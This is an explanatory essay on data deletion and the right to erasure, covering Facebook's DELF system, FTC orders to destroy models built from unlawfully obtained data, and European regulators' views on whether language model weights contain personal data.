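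Facebook's developers define each type of object and each type of link between objects before they use it. DELF makes them add a label that determines what happens to the object at the far end of the link when the object at the near end goes:

- *shallow* deletes only the link, so deleting a photo doesn't delete the account that posted it;
- *deep* deletes the linked object too, so deleting an account deletes its photos;
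- *refcount* deletes the linked object once nothing else links to it through that type of link.

Developers rarely planned for deletion without a reminder. Between April and July 2019, before the rule applied to them, Instagram developers created 70 new link types and arranged for deletion in 14. When DELF forced developers across Facebook to choose a label, an experienced privacy engineer reviewed their choices and judged 97.6% correct. At the rate Facebook was adding link types, that still meant about two wrong labels a day.

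DELF looks for the remaining mistakes in several ways. Before a new type of object goes into use, DELF checks that objects of that type can be deleted, whether through a deep link, by the user directly or on an expiry date. In a sample of 151 new object types, 62.2% failed such checks at some point during development, and the developers then corrected them.

Once a link type is in use, DELF compares its label with how the links behave. If a link and the object it points to always appear at the same moment, they probably belong together and the label should be deep. If many objects link to the same one, as with likes on a photo, it should probably be shallow. On 4,000 link types, these rules found the right label for about three quarters, and 95% of their suggestions were correct. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues treated the developers' labels as correct, so the true accuracy may differ a little.

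DELF also scans samples of stored data for references to objects that no longer exist. Between May 2018 and April 2019, these scans found 3,266 cases in which developers had not arranged for a link's deletion. In one, developers had reused Facebook's mailbox for its new dating service, but the old deletion code handled only Facebook accounts, so deleting a dating account would have left all its private messages behind. DELF flagged the problem while employees were still testing the service.

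Following links automatically can also delete too much. In October 2019, Instagram developers reused a deep link when they built a photo-sharing feature. Users who shared someone else's photo in a thread could then delete the original by deleting the thread. About 17,000 photos disappeared. DELF keeps a copy of everything it deletes in restoration logs for 90 days, and Facebook used these logs to recover the photos.

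The stores that hold those logs make compulsory backups, which would have kept the data for longer than 90 days. Facebook solved this with crypto-shredding. It encrypts the log entries, changes the key every day and keeps each key for 90 days, only in memory.

Of some 12 billion deletions that finished on 31 July 2019, 86% finished within 45 seconds and 99.99999% within 90 days. Overloaded or failing machines, rather than unusual amounts of data, caused most of the slow ones. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues estimate that without DELF's monitoring and retries, up to 14% of deletions might never have finished. These figures come from Facebook's own engineers, but they report enough of the company's mistakes to be fairly convincing. If a company with a dedicated system found thousands of omissions, the broadband company has probably missed some too.

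### Remembering what to forget

To make sure data stays deleted, a company needs a record of what to delete. But a deletion log with entries like "Maria Jensen, tickets, 4 March" is itself a list of people who asked the company to erase their data. Tombstones create the same problem on a smaller scale, because a tombstone in a log-structured merge tree contains the deleted record's key. If the keys are email addresses, a customer's email address stays on disk after their other details are gone.

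For backups, the company can largely avoid the problem by logging a random internal number that can't identify the customer without the deleted record. Someone with an old backup could still connect the number to the customer, but the company can discard the log entry once the last backup containing the record has expired.

A suppression list is harder to handle because it may have no end date. If the former customer has objected to marketing, the company must recognise their email address when it turns up in a partner's contact list, perhaps years later. A random number won't work because the partner's list doesn't contain it.

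The company can instead store a *hash* of the address, a fixed-length code that anyone can compute from the address but can't directly turn back into it. When a new list arrives, the company hashes every address on it and drops any whose hash matches a stored one. This works only for exact matches, so the company should standardize details such as capitalization and spacing before hashing. It will still miss the customer if the list has them under a new address.

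A plain hash gives limited protection, because someone who obtains the list can hash likely addresses and look for matches. Phone numbers are even easier to recover, because there are only about a billion possible UK mobile numbers and a modern graphics card can hash all of them within seconds. A *keyed* hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so a thief who has the list but not the key can't test guesses. Hashing reduces the information the company keeps about the customer, but the hashes remain personal data in its hands, because it must be able to test for matches itself to use the list.

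### What these methods take for granted

All of these methods need discrete records, so that a tombstone or a destroyed key affects only one customer. DELF works only with stores where an index can locate a single entry. Facebook also has large collections of logs and compact statistical summaries, where finding one person's contribution may be impractical or impossible. For such stores, Cohn-Gordon and colleagues list cruder methods: keeping all the data only briefly, anonymising it, or encrypting it on arrival with a key that can be deleted separately.

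The records also need stable identifiers. If the broadband company moves its tickets to new software that renumbers them, an old entry in the deletion log will match nothing, or match another customer's ticket. A search by account number will also miss a note in which an engineer mentioned the customer only as "the man at number 12". The fee-waiving habit has no identifier that the company could log.

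Finally, the company has to know where its copies are. NIST's draft guideline assumes this and treats finding them as out of scope, but adds that an organisation that hasn't done so will probably lose control of some media. DELF can find some unrecorded links by scanning, but only within the data stores it covers. If an employee once exported the tickets to a spreadsheet to prepare the assistant's training data, no tombstone, deletion log or destroyed key will reach that file.

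## When must data and models derived from deleted records go too?

Suppose the broadband company finds and deletes that spreadsheet and every other copy of the former customer's tickets. It still has what it derived from them: a monthly report that counts complaints by town, a table that predicts how likely each customer is to leave, and a support assistant fine-tuned on the tickets. These aren't copies, so deleting the tickets doesn't change them.

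The GDPR and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, treat derived data differently. Under the GDPR, a company must erase any derived data that still relates to an identifiable person. The FTC, in a series of orders since 2019, has made companies destroy models because of how they obtained or used some of the underlying data.

### When derived data can stay

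The company keeps its prediction about the former customer under an account number, so the prediction is personal data and the company must delete it along with the tickets. The company can keep the report's count of 2,310 complaints in a town without recalculating it, because the count was correct when it was made and nobody can tell from it who complained.

Small groups are harder, and recalculating can reveal the data that was deleted. For example, a report for one village might show 41 customers with an average monthly bill of €42. After the company deletes the former customer's record and runs the report again, it shows 40 customers and an average of €41.50. Anyone with both versions can calculate that the deleted customer's monthly bill was (41 × €42) − (40 × €41.50) = €62.

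Many controllers also anonymise the original records and keep them. According to the GDPR's introductory text, data protection law does not apply to information that no longer relates to anyone identifiable by means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Whether anonymisation counts as erasure is debatable. The EDPB notes in a footnote that the EU Court of Justice, in a 2017 case about examination scripts, described erasure as meaning that the scripts are "destroyed". But Article 5 limits only how long a controller may keep data in a form that identifies people, which leaves room to keep them in another form. The EDPB seems to accept this, since its list of good practices includes moving data to a separate system and then deleting or "fully" anonymising them.

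Controllers often anonymise data badly. In the 2025 coordinated action, several authorities found controllers that had only masked part of the data or had *pseudonymised* it, replacing names with codes that someone can still link to people. The EDPB says that this does not meet the GDPR's requirements on deletion. Some controllers wanted to keep the data for statistics, and one authority suspected that others chose anonymisation because their systems made deletion difficult. Some large controllers used weak masking, while some mid-sized ones used strong methods.

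The case of the Danish taxi company Taxa 4x35 shows how little masking can achieve. The company removed names from its ride records but kept the phone numbers, which linked all of a customer's rides. Each record also contained the pickup and destination addresses, so anyone who knew the number could see where its owner had been. Removing the number as well might not have been enough, because a ride from the same house to the same office every morning also points to someone. Datatilsynet reported the company to the police in 2019 and proposed a fine of DKK 1.2 million. Danish courts normally impose such fines, so the proposal shows how the authority read the law and is not a binding ruling.

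### Identifiable to whom?

Data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. The EU Court of Justice considered this on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*, case C-413/23 P. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks in the EU, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the list connecting codes to names. The EU institutions' data protection supervisor (EDPS) objected because the SRB had not told the commenters that Deloitte might receive their comments.

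The Court held that pseudonymised data are personal data for a given holder only if that holder has means it could reasonably use to identify the people concerned. The comments were still personal data for the SRB, which had the list. The Court also decided that the SRB's duty to tell people about recipients depended on the SRB's position when it collected the comments, not on what Deloitte could later do with them.

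If the broadband company replaces the former customer's name with a code and keeps the list, it has therefore erased nothing. Destroying the list helps only if the tickets contain no other clues to the customer's identity, such as a mention of a cable across the drive of the last house in the lane. The ruling makes more difference to a recipient. An analytics firm that received coded tickets and can't trace them may hold no personal data, and the former customer would then have no right to make it delete them. The Court did not decide whether its reasoning about the SRB's duty also applies to Article 19, but if it does, the broadband company would probably still have to tell the firm about the erasure.

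Controllers have asked for clearer guidance on what counts as anonymous. In February 2026 the EDPB was still working on guidelines that would take the SRB ruling into account.

The European Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data, part of its Digital Omnibus package, takes a similar approach. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if somebody else could. The member states oppose the change. Even the Commission's version would do little for a controller that wants to avoid deleting its own records, because a company that has dealt with a customer for years can usually identify them in several ways. It would mostly help organisations that receive data from others, including those that train models on coded data.

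### The FTC's orders

The United States has no general federal right to erasure, so the FTC mostly relies on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and on a law that protects children's privacy online. The first company it ordered to delete algorithms was Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data through an app called GSRApp.

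The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 required Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and anything that "originated, in whole or in part" from them, including "algorithms or equations", within ten days of the order taking effect. The firm also had to give the FTC a sworn list of everyone with whom it had shared any of this material, and it could no longer benefit from the material itself. But the firm had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018, so Research Live (2019) considered the order's effect unclear. The firm did not oppose the FTC's request for a decision, and nobody argued in the proceedings about how far "in part" should extend.

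Similar wording then appeared in settlements with companies that were still in business. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, had promised to use facial recognition only if users opted in and to delete the photos of users who closed their accounts, and had broken both promises. *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data* (Singer and Goodyear, 2021) reports that the settlement, the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, became final in May 2021.

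In March 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a complaint about Kurbo, its weight-management app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that Kurbo had collected children's data without properly informing parents or getting their consent. WW paid a $1.5 million penalty. The law firm Wiley Rein quotes the settlement in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022).

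Three more settlements followed in 2023. Ring, Amazon's home camera company, had let employees and contractors view and label customers' videos for research and development. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) sets out the terms of its settlement. The school platform Edmodo had relied on teachers to obtain the consent that children's privacy law requires, according to the complaint behind the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023). The Department said Edmodo's $6 million penalty was suspended because the company could not pay it. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches. Employees followed, searched and publicly accused innocent customers.

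| Company | Models and algorithms that must go | What can save a model |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | Those "developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from Ever's users | Nothing in the definition |
| WW/Kurbo | Those "developed in whole or in part using Personal Information Collected from Children" through Kurbo | Nothing in the definition |
| Ring | Those "developed in whole or in part from review and annotation" of recordings made before March 2018 | Ring can't reasonably identify the model, or deleting it is technically infeasible |
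| Edmodo | Those "developed in whole or in part" using children's data collected without permission | A parent or school had given permission |
| Rite Aid | In the FTC's summary, those "developed using those images and photos" that the system had led it to collect | Nothing in the summary |

Everalbum, WW, Ring and Edmodo each had 90 days to delete their models and had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

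Under the FTC's wording, Everalbum could keep a user's face embedding, a list of numbers computed from a photo of the face, if the user agreed within the 90 days. The FTC made no such exception for models, so Everalbum had to delete a recognition model trained on thousands of people's photos even if every user later consented.

Ring's terms are much looser. If Ring found it could not delete a model, its chief executive had to identify the model and explain why in a sworn statement. Some European regulators are similarly lenient about backups, but the ICO lets an organisation keep undeletable data only if it stops using them. The clause in Ring's order requires an explanation but does not require Ring to stop using the model.

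Ring also had to delete only the models that it could reasonably identify. Under that rule, a company with poor records of which data trained which model may have fewer models to delete. The Everalbum wording creates the opposite incentive, so Gesser, Rubin and Gressel (2022), lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, advise clients to keep such records, because a company may one day have to prove that its other models never used the tainted data.

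The FTC did not require model deletion in every case. WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Enforcement Actions Against Amazon's Alexa and Ring Divisions* (2023) reports that in its 2023 case about Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, the FTC required the company to delete inactive child accounts and certain voice recordings and location data, and prohibited it from using them to train algorithms. The terms it describes apply to future training and leave open what happens to models already trained on the recordings.

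### OkCupid and Clarifai

The FTC used the remedy again in 2024, against the security software company Avast. Its approach then became milder. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid and its parent, Match Group. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) calls this the agency's first section 5 privacy case under its current chair, Andrew Ferguson.

In 2014, Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the AI company Clarifai, asked one of OkCupid's founders for data. OkCupid's founders were investors in Clarifai. OkCupid handed over nearly three million users' photos, along with location and demographic data. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that there was no formal agreement and no limit on what Clarifai could do with the photos, and that OkCupid did not tell its users. OkCupid's own privacy policy ruled out such sharing.

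The settlement prohibits OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting what they do with personal data, including the extent to which they delete it. The companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid no penalty, according to PPC Land's *OkCupid gave nearly 3 million user photos to a facial recognition startup* (2026). Venable notes that, unlike many earlier FTC privacy orders, this one does not require the companies to run a continuing compliance programme or notify users.

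Although the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of anything, the company certified to the agency on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the photos. Nine days later it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that it had also deleted any models trained on them and had not shared the data with third parties. A certificate is limited evidence of what happened on a company's servers. The Next Web reports that Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models, and that nobody outside the company knows whether versions of them survive in licensed or derived products.

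The FTC's order bound the company that gave the photos away. Clarifai, which had built models from those photos, deleted the models without being a party to the case. The users got roughly what an order like Everalbum's would have required, but 12 years after the transfer, which gave Clarifai plenty of time to profit from the models or replace them with better ones.

### Does destroying the model fit the wrong?

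Regulators usually justify model deletion by saying that a company shouldn't keep what it gained by breaking the law. When the FTC announced the Everalbum settlement, Rohit Chopra, then one of its commissioners, said that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", and criticised earlier decisions that let violators keep technology gained this way. A company that only has to delete the photos after training a model on them loses very little, because the photos have already served their purpose.

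The threat is also a strong deterrent because, as Gesser and colleagues point out, a complex model can take years and millions of dollars to develop. The same dataset often trains several models, and one model's output may feed another, so one batch of unlawful data can force a company to delete a whole chain of models. The remedy became more useful to the FTC after the US Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management* (2021) that the agency couldn't recover money under the provision it had been using to do so.

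A court is less certain to impose the remedy on a company that fights it. Most of the FTC's cases end in settlements, and Gesser and colleagues note that the agency can obtain terms in a settlement that a court might not order. The legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend thinks the FTC does have the power, because deleting a model restricts a company's future conduct and doesn't take back past profits. For the same reason, he considers "disgorgement", the legal term for giving up profits, the wrong name for the remedy. Margot Kaminski summarises his argument and an article by Christina Lee in a 2025 review for the online law journal Jotwell.

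Wilf-Townsend's main objection concerns proportion. The FTC's wording amounts to what Wilf-Townsend calls a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a small amount of unlawful data condemns the entire model, wherever its value came from. Let $D$ be a model's training data, $U$ the unlawful part, and $V(D)$ the value of a model trained on $D$. Under "in whole or in part", the model has to go if $U$ contains anything at all. Wilf-Townsend would also ask how much of the value depends on $U$, which can be written as

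$$\frac{V(D) - V(D \setminus U)}{V(D)}$$

where $D \setminus U$ is the training data without the unlawful part. For a large language model trained on an enormous collection of text, the fraction may be close to zero. A court could still order deletion after considering how blameworthy the company was, what hardship the order would cause, and whether a milder remedy such as unlearning or filtering would do.

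Kaminski replies that this would bring back a problem that model deletion avoids. American privacy law has always struggled to put a price on harm, and a deletion order doesn't require one. The formula shows the difficulty, because finding $V(D \setminus U)$ requires training a model without the unlawful data or estimating how well it would work. A deletion order does little damage to a company that can retrain quickly and cheaply. If retraining is expensive, the order could do a great deal of damage, but a court would struggle to calculate whether that damage is justified.

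The broadband company could face either situation. If 40 of its 400,000 training tickets (0.01%) came from children whose data it had collected unlawfully, it would have to delete the fine-tuned model under the Everalbum wording. It could train another on the remaining tickets, probably for a modest sum. Losing the base model would be far more serious, because the company didn't make it and can't rebuild it, and many other businesses may depend on it.

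Lee's criticism is based on such dependencies. Different companies collect data, train a general model, adapt it and sell products that use it. An order to destroy the general model can shut down products whose makers did nothing wrong, and it may barely affect a wrongdoer elsewhere in the chain. Lee would still accept such an order if the offence was egregious or the potential harm very large, but not in most cases.

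A defender can answer that an innocent party usually isn't entitled to keep something that was wrongfully taken, and that the risk encourages companies to check what they buy. Gesser and colleagues advise their clients to find out how a supplier obtained its training data. A third party also isn't always a bystander, since Clarifai had asked for the photos. The defence is weakest for a small business that rents a model from a large supplier and can't realistically inspect the data behind it.

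The orders can also miss copies that have left the company. Cambridge Analytica had to name the recipients of its data, and Rite Aid had to tell third parties to delete images and the algorithms made from them. Everalbum's deletion clause has no comparable duty, although the company also traded as Paravision and sold facial recognition to other businesses. An order may not cover a model trained on another model's output, either. Cambridge Analytica's order covered anything that "originated" in part from the data, which is broad enough to include such a model. Everalbum had to delete models developed "using" its users' biometric information, and it could have argued that a model trained only on another model's output had not used any.

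### A lawful model with a bad habit

Except for the order against Rite Aid, all of these orders concern data that a company allegedly obtained, used or kept improperly. Those orders don't help with the support assistant's habit of waiving late fees. Assuming the company was entitled to train on its old tickets, the habit has no unlawful source, and it would be just as unwelcome if every customer in the tickets had consented.

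Rite Aid comes closer, because the FTC objected to what the system did to people in the shops. Lee concludes that the FTC has been using two remedies under one name. One takes away what a company built from unlawful data. The other resembles a product recall, which depends on whether a product is dangerous in normal use and doesn't require wrongdoing. The EU's AI Act also lets authorities order the recall or withdrawal of AI systems.

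The FTC's order against Rite Aid was an imperfect example of a recall. The retailer had to delete algorithms developed from the images it had collected, but these may not have included the recognition software that made the false matches, which came from outside suppliers. The FTC dealt with that software's behaviour mainly by banning Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and requiring it to stop using any similar system whose risks it couldn't control.

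A recall also allows smaller steps than destruction. Lee's examples range from warning labels and minor repairs to halting production and refunding buyers. The broadband company would want something close to a minor repair to fix the fee waivers, because the assistant is otherwise useful. Destroying the fine-tune would stop the waivers while the company had no replacement. But a deletion order would not prevent the company from training a new fine-tune on the same lawful tickets, which still show staff waiving fees and leave out the supervisor's phone call.

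## Does the right to erasure reach inside a trained model?

The broadband company has deleted the former customer's tickets, but the model it fine-tuned on them still answers customers. Article 17 covers the model only if its weights contain personal data. European regulators have disagreed about whether weights can contain personal data, and the EU Court of Justice has not ruled on the question for language models.

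### Hamburg: nothing to erase

In 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) gave the firmest "no" to this question. According to its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, language models store no personal data, so keeping one on a server is not processing personal data, and nobody can demand erasure from the model itself. People can still demand erasure from the system around it, such as from its chat logs or a database it searches.

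The argument starts from how models handle text. Software splits "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller" and converts each into a number. The model has no entry for the whole name. Training only makes "ller" more likely to follow "Mü" than, say, "he", which would form "Mühe", the German word for effort. HmbBfDI contrasts this with IP addresses, examination answers and vehicle identification numbers, all of which the EU Court has treated as potentially personal data. Each of those points to a particular person or something a person owns, while HmbBfDI sees the relations between tokens as patterns of language that point to nobody. Datatilsynet had taken a similar view in 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical report.

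HmbBfDI knew that researchers had extracted training data from models, especially fine-tuned ones, but replied that data are personal only if someone can identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. An attacker needs expertise, as well as the original training data to tell a memorised sentence from an invented one. One research team put the cost of its attack at $200, but HmbBfDI points out that this covered only the queries. The team also needed skilled staff and nine terabytes of text for comparison. Breaking through a developer's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany.

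The point about tokens would also imply that a ticket saved as a text file contains no personal data, since its characters mean nothing on their own. The information is in their order, and a model that reliably completes "the customer at 12 Mill Lane is" with "going through a divorce" has kept that order too. HmbBfDI is probably right about most tickets, which contribute only slightly to patterns shared by thousands of others, but wrong about the few that a model memorises.

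The effort required depends on who is trying. A stranger would struggle to extract a ticket and confirm that it was real. The broadband company would find this easier, because it has the fine-tuned model on its own server and had the tickets until last week.

### The EDPB: it depends on what someone can extract

In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the EDPB for an opinion, noting that the national authorities had no common position. The EDPB replied that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which says that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. Authorities have to decide case by case whether a model contains personal data.

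Some models can never count as anonymous because their purpose is to give out data about people in the training set. One of the EDPB's examples is a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice. Any other model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data went into the training: that someone extracts the person's data directly from the model, and that someone obtains them by querying it, deliberately or by accident. With $p_i^{\text{direct}}$ and $p_i^{\text{query}}$ as the two likelihoods for person $i$, the test is

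$$\max_i \, \max\left(p_i^{\text{direct}},\, p_i^{\text{query}}\right) \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the highest likelihood that still counts as insignificant. The EDPB gives no number for it. The test looks at the worst case, so a low average is not enough. If nobody can recover anything from 399,999 of the company's 400,000 tickets but someone can recover the last one, the fine-tune is not anonymous.

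The likelihoods depend on all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. An authority considers the cost and time involved, the available technology, and any other information that would help identify someone. It must also consider people who access the model without permission. A model that anyone can download may therefore need to withstand more testing than one that only a few employees can reach.

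The controller has to produce the evidence. The EDPB expects records of how the controller chose and cleaned the training data, and of who tested the model, when and how. Tests against well-known attacks show only that the model resists those attacks. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the controller took effective measures, it can find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance. Under HmbBfDI's approach, the broadband company could answer the former customer without examining the fine-tune.

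### When a regulator can order a model erased

The EDPB also considered models trained on unlawfully processed data. An authority that finds an infringement can fine the controller, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the controller to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. Where partial erasure is not possible, the authority can order the controller to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, if that is proportionate. It may consider the risks to the people concerned, the gravity of the infringement, the amount of personal data, the technical and financial feasibility of the measure, and whether the controller could correct the infringement in another way, such as by retraining the model. The FTC's order against Everalbum did not allow for weighing such factors.

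Erasing part of a dataset after a model has been trained on it doesn't change the model. The EDPB says that a controller ordered to delete certain data could not keep processing them. If the model's weights still contain those data, the controller would presumably have to retrain or withdraw the model, but the EDPB doesn't say so directly.

A company that trained a model unlawfully may also be able to keep it. The EDPB considers that if the company can show that running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation and the earlier breach should not affect that operation. An authority can still act against the training. This approach is much more lenient than the American idea that a company should forfeit what it gained by breaking the law.

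A business that uses someone else's model has its own duties. The EDPB expects it to check where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. HmbBfDI holds the developer alone responsible for unlawful training.

None of this fits the former customer's case very well, because the company was entitled to train on the tickets and the customer is relying on the ordinary right to have data erased once a company no longer needs it. The French regulator has published the most practical advice on such requests.

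### CNIL: identify, retrain or filter

The CNIL follows the EDPB's test and considers that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, particularly about public figures. Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) sets out what a developer should do when someone wants their data removed from such a model.

A developer that receives an erasure request first has to find out whether the model has retained anything about the person. The effect of each training example is spread across the model's weights, so the developer usually can't look the person up there. CNIL recommends searching the training data, if the developer still has it, and then testing whether the model reproduces information from it. For generative models, CNIL suggests testing with a prepared list of prompts. The person can help by supplying prompts that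 brought out their data. A correct answer doesn't prove memorisation, because the model may have guessed it from other data or, in some systems, the answer may have come from a connected document store. If the developer can't rule out memorisation, CNIL wants it to tell the person.

The broadband company should therefore have tested the fine-tuned model before deleting the tickets. Now it doesn't know which details to look for unless the former customer supplies them.

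If the model has memorised the data, the most effective remedy is to correct the training data and retrain. The developer can handle several requests in one training run. The usual deadline still applies, so even with the full extension, retraining every three months would barely meet it. If the developer can't retrain in time, it can use a filter until the next run. It also has to give users the new version and should encourage them to delete old ones.

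Where retraining would be disproportionate, temporarily or for good, CNIL recommends filtering the system's output. The developer must show that the filter is effective and that nobody can get around it. CNIL prefers a general rule to a blacklist of people who have made requests. For example, software can recognise personal names in an answer and replace them. A blacklist is itself sensitive, like the suppression lists companies keep for marketing, and the filter's behaviour can reveal who is on it. If an assistant discusses every customer in a street except one, users may infer that this person was in the training data and objected.

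A general rule is awkward for a support assistant, which has to use the current customer's name and address. The company could remove only the personal details that don't appear in that customer's account or in the conversation.

CNIL gives two examples of proportionality. In the first, a public figure asks to be removed from a large language model that properly informs users about the roles of public figures. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse. In the second, an insurance model trained on real cases reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim, and the controller must in principle offer a solution. The former customer's position is much closer to the second. Retraining the company's fine-tune would also probably cost little, which makes a refusal hard to justify.

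CNIL has become more flexible. CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024) described retraining as the only remedy for models, wherever this was not disproportionate. In February 2025, after a public consultation, CNIL's *AI and GDPR* (2025) announced that cost, technical impossibility or practical difficulty may sometimes justify refusing a request. The current text adds filters as a remedy, but warns that developers may later have to grant requests they can now refuse if techniques for identifying people's data and for unlearning improve.

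### A tool for testing extraction

Both the EDPB's test and CNIL's advice require someone to attack a model and see what comes out. Researchers have published many such attacks, but smaller companies may struggle to choose and run them. In June 2025 CNIL started PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models), an 18-month project to build a shared software library for these tests. Its partners are the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital expertise centre PEReN, and a research project led by the computer science institute Inria.

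The CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for volunteer testers, explains the most basic attack, membership inference, which tries to determine whether a person's data were in the training set. The tester gives the model a record and measures how confidently it responds. If a medical model responds with almost 100% confidence to one patient's file but with less confidence to similar files, it was probably trained on that file. The tester can judge how much confidence is suspicious by training comparison models on data they control. Other attacks try to infer a missing detail about someone or reconstruct the training data.

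HmbBfDI objects that membership inference shows what a developer probably used for training, not what the model stores. The objection has some force, since learning that the former customer's ticket was in the training set is different from reading the ticket. But if a model was trained only on data from people with lung cancer, showing that someone was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. The EDPB lists membership inference among the attacks that controllers should test for.

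The partners planned to begin testing in April 2026 and continue the project into the autumn, but appear not to have published results yet. A shared tool would make claims of anonymity easier to compare. It would not settle how high a likelihood can be and still count as "insignificant", and it would not help with the fee-waiving habit, which contains no personal data to extract.

### What the courts have said

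The clearest rulings on memorisation come from copyright law. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI had unlawfully reproduced the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that the court also found that OpenAI had unlawfully reproduced them by embedding them in the model's parameters.

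GEMA won again in July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno in a case about six compositions. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno has to pay damages. According to *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026), the court held that the model contains copies because people can get the originals back out. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards part of the original.

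That comparison is a good answer to HmbBfDI's argument that weights differ from encrypted text because no key can restore the training data completely. An MP3 can't restore a recording completely either, but it clearly contains the song.

The rulings have limited weight for data protection. A court deciding a copyright case asks whether a model reproduces a work, and it doesn't have to consider who can identify a person. Well-known lyrics also tend to appear many times in training data, which makes memorisation more likely, whereas the former customer's complaint may have appeared only once.

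Copyright law is also unsettled. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, described the OpenAI judgment as a first-instance ruling that was not yet final. OpenAI decided to appeal, and Preiss and Hersey (2025), in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, expected the appeal to focus on whether memorisation counts as reproduction. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, a UK court had held that a model is not an infringing copy. A Hungarian case before the EU Court of Justice, C-250/25, could clarify how EU copyright law applies to language models.

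Data protection authorities have enforced very little in this area. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis. The Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds, so it did not decide whether the training was lawful. A complaint closer to the former customer's came from the Austrian privacy group noyb, which said in April 2024 that ChatGPT gave a false date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI had refused to correct or erase it. The Austrian authority passed the case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base, and the Irish regulator was still handling it in March 2025.

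### Does a filter put data "beyond use"?

An organisation that uses a filter leaves the data in place and promises that nobody will see them. The ICO's 2012 conditions for data that an organisation can't delete rely on a similar promise, so we can use them to judge a filter, though only by analogy.

| ICO condition | A backup waiting to expire | A filtered model in service |
|---|---|---|
| No use in decisions about anyone, or in a way that affects the person | Met while nobody searches or restores it | Doubtful, because the weights help to produce every answer |
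| No access for other organisations | Met if the company keeps it to itself | Met only if no other organisation can reach the weights |
| Appropriate security | Restricted access and encryption | The same, plus resistance to extraction through ordinary questions |
| Permanent deletion when possible | Met when the backup expires | Met only if retraining or withdrawal removes the data |

The condition about use causes the most trouble, because the assistant, unlike an idle backup, runs its weights for every reply.

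Much of what the model learned from the former customer's tickets is harmless. The tickets may have helped it learn how people describe a broken router, and using that pattern to help somebody else affects the former customer no more than counting them among 2,310 complaints does. Memorised details are the problem. Suppose the model has linked the customer's name with the note about getting angry when engineers arrive late. If the customer signs up again, the assistant could become more guarded when their name appears. Its reply would contain no personal data from the tickets, so the filter would let it through, but the company would still be using the old note in a way that affects the customer.

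Law firm Squire Patton Boggs makes a related criticism of the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), on which public consultation closed on 30 October. The EDPB says that measures against memorisation and regurgitation can count in favour of a developer that relies on its legitimate interests to collect training data from the web. The firm's blog post *Regulating the Irreversible* (Privacy World, 2026) objects that output filters don't reduce the intrusion, because the data stay in the weights and the filters only keep them out of the output.

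Privacy World also rejects a comparison with search engines. In case C-136/17, the EU Court allowed search engines some flexibility over sensitive data, which Privacy World attributes to their ability to remove a result for one person, on request and verifiably. A model has no equivalent. This slightly overstates the difference, since removing a search result is also a kind of filtering. The web page stays online, and a search that doesn't use the person's name may still find it. But the search engine doesn't publish that page, whereas the broadband company controls both the filter and the weights behind it.

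The best argument for filters is that the ICO's conditions are the wrong test. The company has to leave a backup alone because anyone who opens it can read the tickets. Nobody can read a ticket in the model's weights, and if nobody can extract one by any reasonably likely means either, the system's users are not handling personal data and there is nothing to put beyond use. CNIL accepts a version of this argument in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), under which a model may contain personal data while the *use* of a system built on it falls outside the GDPR.

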